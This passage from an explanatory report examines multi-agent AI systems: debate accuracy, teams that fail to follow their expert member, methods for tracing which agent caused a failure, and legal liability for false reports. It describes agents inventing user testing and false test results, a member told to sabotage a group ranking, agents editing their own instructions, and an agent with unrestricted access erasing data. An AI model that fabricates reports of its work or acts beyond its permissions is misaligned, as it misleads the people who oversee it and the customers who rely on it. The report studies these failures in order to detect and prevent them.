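| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, science and logic | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
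| Llama-3.1-8B, science and logic | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate did worse than solitary revision in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and companies pay for.

The causes varied. On science and logic, agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 70% to 86% of the time. Ministral's collapse in mathematics seems to have come more from confusion than persuasion. Its copies abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading their peers' answers, but they moved to the majority's answer only 26.5% of the time, and agreement within the team fell. After reading their peers' answers, Qwen agents corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than they abandoned of their right ones, yet the team's vote was still less accurate. These are small models, and current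 ones might argue better.

A simple instruction may not be enough to prevent the damage. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a prompt that rewarded agents for being right, modeled on studies in which money made people's answers to political questions less partisan. The agents gave up correct answers about as often as before. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) also links failed debates to agents that agree too readily, but finds teams of three more resistant than pairs. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), adding agents generally raised accuracy, while adding rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered it. These results favor collecting each reviewer's verdict before that reviewer sees any others.

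### Teams and their best member

A manager could still get good results from a mixed team by working out who knows most and following that agent. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether teams do this without a manager. Four agents on different models discussed each question for four rounds and voted. In a second version, the researchers told the team which member was the expert on that question. There were 100 questions from each of five tests:

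| Test | Team | Team told who the expert is | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

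Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. These figures make the shortfall look worse than it is, because the "best member" was chosen separately for each question and was nearly always whoever happened to be right. On four tests, teams scored one or two points below the single model that was best overall, which could be chance. In mathematics, they scored about ten points below it. When teams knew which member was the expert, they beat that model on four of the five tests. But the researchers identified the expert using the correct answers, which a company wouldn't have.

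The teams did much worse in exercises from organizational psychology, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon. One agent, the expert, had the official explanations. Its team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's when nobody knew who the expert was, and 82% more when everybody did. Human teams usually match an expert they can identify, but these agents, which ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, sought a compromise. In one transcript, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the list, and another agent replied by proposing eighth place. The more a team compromised, the worse it did.

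Compromise had the advantage that when the researchers told a member to sabotage the ranking, the others diluted its influence too. Compromise makes less sense for progress reports. If one agent says that no user testing took place and another describes eight sessions, "testing is partly complete" is false whichever agent is right.

### What distinguishes review that works

Mixing models can help if they fail in different ways. In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag, and the group has to name the country. The best teams combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. On their own, the two models were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country whose flag didn't. In *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026), Tanaka says that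 "voting only works if the population is diverse."

The game also has a version in which a manager reads the agents' reports but never sees the flag, as a manager agent in a company might. With the same eight observers, a GPT-5.4 manager was right 57% of the time and a GPT-4o manager about 48%. So the choice of manager matters, but neither did well without seeing the evidence. In another version, where all the agents read each other's reports, instructions on how to weigh the reports raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When GPT-4o agents talked in pairs, accuracy peaked at 16 agents, and larger groups tended to split between the right country and a plausible wrong one. The game is a deliberately simple model, so its percentages don't carry over to a company.

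For catching false reports, access to the system state seems to matter more than using a different model as the reviewer. The agent that corrected the Village vote ran on a model from a different company, but it succeeded by opening the tally. Claudius improved its price quotes by looking things up, without a new reviewer. Access doesn't guarantee a correction, however, since the agents at Helios had the decisive evidence and did not correct the record.

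The evidence for a duty to disagree is mixed. In the fault-injection tests, judge and inspector agents helped groups recover from many errors. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* also recommends designs that build in constructive dissent. But Cash used its power to refuse more than 100 times and approved far more often. A duty to object probably works best with a definite standard, such as "reject any report of user testing that has no recording". A reviewer applying such a standard is carrying out an external check, which a program could often do more cheaply.

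Reviewing agents may still be useful for checking claims that no program can test, such as whether a summary of ten interviews leaves out the unhappy customers. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, groups with a central coordinator overlooked established information less often than single agents did, so comparing accounts can expose some omissions.

### How much does review add to an external check?

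None of these studies measured what a reviewing agent adds once a program has compared a report with the records. A reviewer's overall catch rate isn't enough to work this out. Suppose a program catches 80 of 100 false reports, and a reviewer alone catches 50. If all 50 are among the program's 80, the reviewer adds nothing, but if they include 10 of the 20 that the program missed, using both leaves only 10 uncaught.

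An experiment in a simulated company with complete records could directly test whether AI reviewers catch false reports. A program would check whatever a real company could check in each report, though it would miss some omissions and misleading claims. Reviewers would then judge every report without seeing the program's result. Some would run on the same model as the agent that wrote the report and others on a different one, and half of each group would have access to the records. In another condition, the agent that wrote the report would reread it with the same token budget as a reviewer, because in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests revising alone worked at least as well as debating.

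The main result would be the share of the program's misses that each kind of reviewer catches. If the program misses a fifth of 300 false reports, 60 would remain. That would give the study about an 80% chance of distinguishing a reviewer that catches 10% of them from one that catches 30%. The researchers should also count the true reports that each reviewer wrongly flags, and record reviewers' verdicts before and after they see each other's.

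If reviewers miss false reports mainly because they share the author's blind spots, a different model should catch more of the remaining ones even when it sees only the text. If they miss them mainly because they lack information, the author's own model should do nearly as well once it can open the records, and the company could pay for that access instead of a second vendor.

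## Who is answerable for a false report?

Some false reports will get past every check and may lead a company to release faulty software or mislead a customer. Asking who was responsible can mean asking where the work went wrong, which agent was supposed to get it right, or which person or firm must answer for the damage. Logs can help locate the error, the company's division of work identifies the agent, and law and contracts determine who pays. An agent can't pay compensation, so a person or firm must answer for the damage even when the mistake was entirely an agent's.

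### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose the made-up booking company is about to release version 12 of its app, which has a fault in the payment page:

| Step | Agent | What it does or writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | Asks the tester to run the payment tests on version 12 |
| 2 | Tester | Runs them on version 11 by mistake, and all 118 pass |
| 3 | Tester | "All 118 payment tests pass." |
| 4 | Reviewer | "Looks good. Approved." |
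| 5 | Manager | "Version 12 has passed all payment tests." |
| 6 | Support | Tells customers that version 12 is fully tested |

The manager agent writes the first plainly false sentence, and the support agent passes it on to the people it harms. But the cause is the tester's mistake at step 2, because the tests would have found the fault if the tester had used the right version.

Most of the entries look reasonable on their own. The tester reported a real result, the reviewer approved a message with no visible error, and the manager combined the two. No single message contains the whole mistake. Shen and colleagues saw a similar problem when agents divided a job and nobody kept track of its ethical limits.

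If the company's log keeps only messages, it omits step 2, and a reader would probably blame the manager, which added "version 12" to a result that didn't mention a version. The tester's standing instructions may also have named version 11 as the current release because a person forgot to update them. A reader could find that out only from a log that includes what each agent was given to read.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much such gaps in the records hinder finding the cause of a failure. They examined 184 failures from an earlier collection that recorded only agents' outputs, and concluded that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them. They then collected 220 failures with full records, including instructions and inputs. An AI investigator correctly identified the responsible agent in 66% of these cases and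 the faulty step in 30%. When it was given only the outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%.

### Which step was the cause?

The earlier collection comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who also gave the field its usual definition of a cause. Take a failed run, correct one action, leave everything before it unchanged and let the later steps adjust. If the run now succeeds, the original action was a decisive error. In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the run after correcting what agent i did at step t. The pair (i, t) is a decisive error if

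Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes led to the failure, the earliest counts as the cause. At the booking company, the reviewer could also have saved the release by asking which version the tester had used, but the tester's mistake came first.

Chen and colleagues apply a different rule, under which a mistake isn't decisive while another agent still has the job of catching it. If the reviewer's duties included checking the version, the failure at step 4 counts as the cause. A developer using the first rule would look at the original fault, while one using the second would look at the duty that was neglected. A company that wants to compare its agents' records should therefore use the same rule throughout.

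Under both rules, a single party is answerable, which suits an error cascade better than mutual reinforcement. Blaming o3 for first mentioning the AI Village's nonexistent mailing list would explain how the search began, but not why all four agents kept searching for days.

### How well can software find the cause?

Who&When, a collection by Zhang and colleagues, contains 184 failure logs from 127 groups of agents that had tried to answer research questions. An algorithm assembled all but one of the groups, and people designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

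The researchers tested three ways of using a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the cause. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time.

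Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model to find the step that caused a failure. To get enough training examples, they replayed failed runs, correcting one action at a time until the result changed, and inserted errors at known steps in successful runs. In one case, a group of agents gave the wrong sales region for a company. A general-purpose model attributed the failure to a coding error at step 6. The trained model traced it to step 2, where a web-browsing agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, although the evidence of this appeared only at step 11.

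The best results of 2026 come from methods that follow information through the log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which earlier steps each step drew on, mark suspicious steps, and trace their sources and effects. In one run, a browsing agent fetched a correct table of films at step 12. Another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared two rankings at step 16, and the wrong total came out at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works back through handoffs and repeated names or figures, so the model has less to read.

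| Method tested on Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best simple prompts with GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, the trained model AgenTracer | 66.6% | 30.4% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The table exaggerates the progress somewhat. The first two rows give equal weight to the automatically assembled groups and to Magentic-One, while the last two count every log equally, which gives more weight to the automatic groups' shorter, easier logs. Newer models alone don't explain the gains, though. GLM-5.2 found the right step only 17.9% of the time when it read the whole log at once.

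Knowing where information came from may not be enough, because an agent can misread a correct source. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The researchers therefore also check, at selected handoffs, whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. Tracing alone had given mixed results, but adding these checks raised accuracy in identifying the exact step at fault by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of logs where they tested the addition.

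Scores on a newer collection, Who&When Pro, are much higher but need more caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run. Deng and colleagues found the exact step with the error in 80.3% of a sample of its text runs. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed that inserted errors can leave traces that reveal them. In runs from two of the collection's systems, a simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the errors, even though it judged each step in isolation and so could not have compared a claim with evidence from other steps.

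This problem is worst for models trained on such labels. Xu and Gao trained some that scored almost 100%, but accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when they added harmless text after the errors. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, so Deng and colleagues' result, which didn't involve such training, is probably less affected. Even so, natural errors seem harder to find. Guo and colleagues found the exact step in 80.9% of Magentic-One runs with inserted errors and in 31.0% of those that failed naturally, although the natural failures also tended to have longer logs.

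Long runs are a serious obstacle for a company whose agents work for days. On runs that averaged 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step at most 23.6% of the time, and came within five steps of it 36.2% of the time. A company can use such a tool to choose where to start reading, but shouldn't use it to assign blame. All these tests also start with a run known to have failed. A company whose records include an invented round of user testing may not know there is anything to investigate.

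### Recording why an agent changed its view

A log could also record the moment when an agent starts relying on a claim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose this. By a "belief" they mean a stored commitment that guides what an agent does next, and they don't claim that models believe things as people do. Each belief would have five entries. For the developer agent that accepted the invented user testing in the booking company, the record might look like this, with made-up values:

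| Entry | Before Tuesday's exchange | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the belief that testing took place | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Uncertainty | High | Low |
| Evidence | Team log | Team log, product agent's confirmation |
| Reliability of the sources | Medium | Medium |
| Susceptibility to manipulation | Low | Low |

The record would show that the developer agent became much more confident because of one message, and that no recording or calendar entry supported the change. An ordinary chat log contains the same messages but doesn't show which ones the agent relied on.

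Li and colleagues also want the system to act on these records. A "cognitive firewall" would reject a large change that exploits a susceptible belief and lacks enough evidence. A separate control would reduce the influence of agreement from an agent's colleagues when their sources aren't independent, they offer little evidence or they seem to be coordinating. In the booking company, this control should have kept the product agent's confirmation from counting as new evidence.

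The extra layer needs a language model to turn messages into structured records, which takes computing time and can introduce errors. The firewall may also block true claims, and detailed records of what persuades the system's users could threaten their privacy. Li and colleagues acknowledge the accuracy and privacy problems, and suggest limiting the checks to agents directly involved in an important update.

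They have built and tested a prototype, but only against deception and attacks. On 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, it reduced the share of unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2%, while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless cases. In 400 cases where attackers tried to make an agent use a harmful tool, the agent chose the tool 6.5% of the time without the prototype and never with it. Neither test involved an honest misunderstanding or a false report of finished work.

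The evidence entry is the weak point in records of work reports, because a model that can invent eight user sessions can also invent a reason to believe they happened. The record is much more useful if software fills in that entry with a link to the file or command the agent actually used, as in evidence-bearing reports.

### Which person or firm must answer?

A customer who has lost money doesn't need to know which agent made the mistake. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said that passengers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket, but the airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate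 legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

In discussing a German ruling on Google's AI summaries, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for treating a company's AI like its employees. An employer is usually liable for harm its employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. In the narrower Air Canada decision, the tribunal found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had compared its agents' reports with the system state could argue that it had taken reasonable care, but under the employee rule it would still have to pay.

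There are good reasons to hold the deploying company responsible. It chooses the agents' roles and tools, decides which claims reach customers and can add checks. But it can't retrain the model or see how the developer trained it, which is an argument for making developers share the liability.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive partly achieves this. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. If a defective model is built into another company's product, both the model's developer and the product's maker can be liable.

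But the directive will rarely help with a false progress report. It covers individuals who suffer injury, damage to property or loss of personal data files, and excludes purely financial losses and claims by companies. If an agent falsely reported that a medical device had passed its safety tests and a patient was hurt, the patient might have a claim. The booking company could not use the directive to recover the cost of redesigning its payment page. It would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, and such contracts often limit what the supplier must pay.

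Responsibility is even harder to assign when several people can give an agent orders. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who sets it up and controls its permissions, from the provider of the model and from everyone else who talks to it. In their deleted-email case, the researcher who approved the reset was not the owner, but the owner had given the agent unrestricted access to its machine. The team had also ignored a warning from the makers of OpenClaw that their agent software was not meant for several users. Each of these decisions contributed to the result, and Shapira and colleagues treat the question of who should answer for such harm as unresolved.

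Shapira and colleagues also point out that a name displayed in a chat doesn't prove that the person has the right to give orders. The agents they studied could edit their own operating instructions, so the instructions in force when something went wrong were not necessarily the owner's. A company could reduce both problems by verifying who gives each order and keeping a copy of every change to the instructions. The researchers also judge that their agents could carry out defined tasks but could not reliably recognize when to hand a decision back to a person. An owner who delegates work expecting the agent to ask when in doubt may therefore never be asked.

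### Can someone who reads only summaries supervise?

Companies often name a human supervisor to show that someone is in charge. One objection is that this supervision is nominal if the person reads only what the agents write. Evan Ratliff, who was the only human at HurumoAI most of the time, heard about its user testing from an agent. At the booking company, a person who read "Version 12 has passed all payment tests" would have had no reason to stop the release.

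Supervisors can't realistically read every log. The experts who labelled Who&When spent about 27 minutes on each log, and they already knew that every run had failed. At that pace, a company with 200 runs a day would need about 90 hours of reading daily. It seems unfair to make a supervisor personally liable for mistakes that nobody in that position could have noticed, and doing so wouldn't make the reports more accurate.

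One reply is that managers of human organizations also depend on summaries. We expect the head of a large company to have a working system for catching false invoices, not to reread every invoice. By the same reasoning, a supervisor of AI agents is responsible for how their reports are checked, not for each sentence in them. The comparison works only if the supervisor can open the records and has the authority to stop the work. Ratliff could have asked to see the recordings of the user tests, but someone with access only to a dashboard of summaries could not.

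Random checks make the job manageable. If 10% of reports are false, a supervisor who compares 20 randomly chosen reports with the system state has an 88% chance of finding at least one false one. If only 2% are false, the chance is 33%, so claims that are rarely false but harmful when they are, such as those about safety, need a check every time. Software that looks for the causes of failures can also help. The simple methods that Zhang and colleagues tested were often wrong about individual failures, but they all correctly identified the agent most often at fault in Magentic-One. A supervisor could use a tally of such results to decide which agents' reports to check more often.

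Another reply is to have people approve only actions that are hard to undo. This gives them less to read, but their approval is a weak safeguard if it rests on the agent's own description. The researcher who wanted the email deleted approved the reset twice, and the email was still not deleted. A request that listed exactly what the reset would erase would have shown that the copy on the provider's server was not included.
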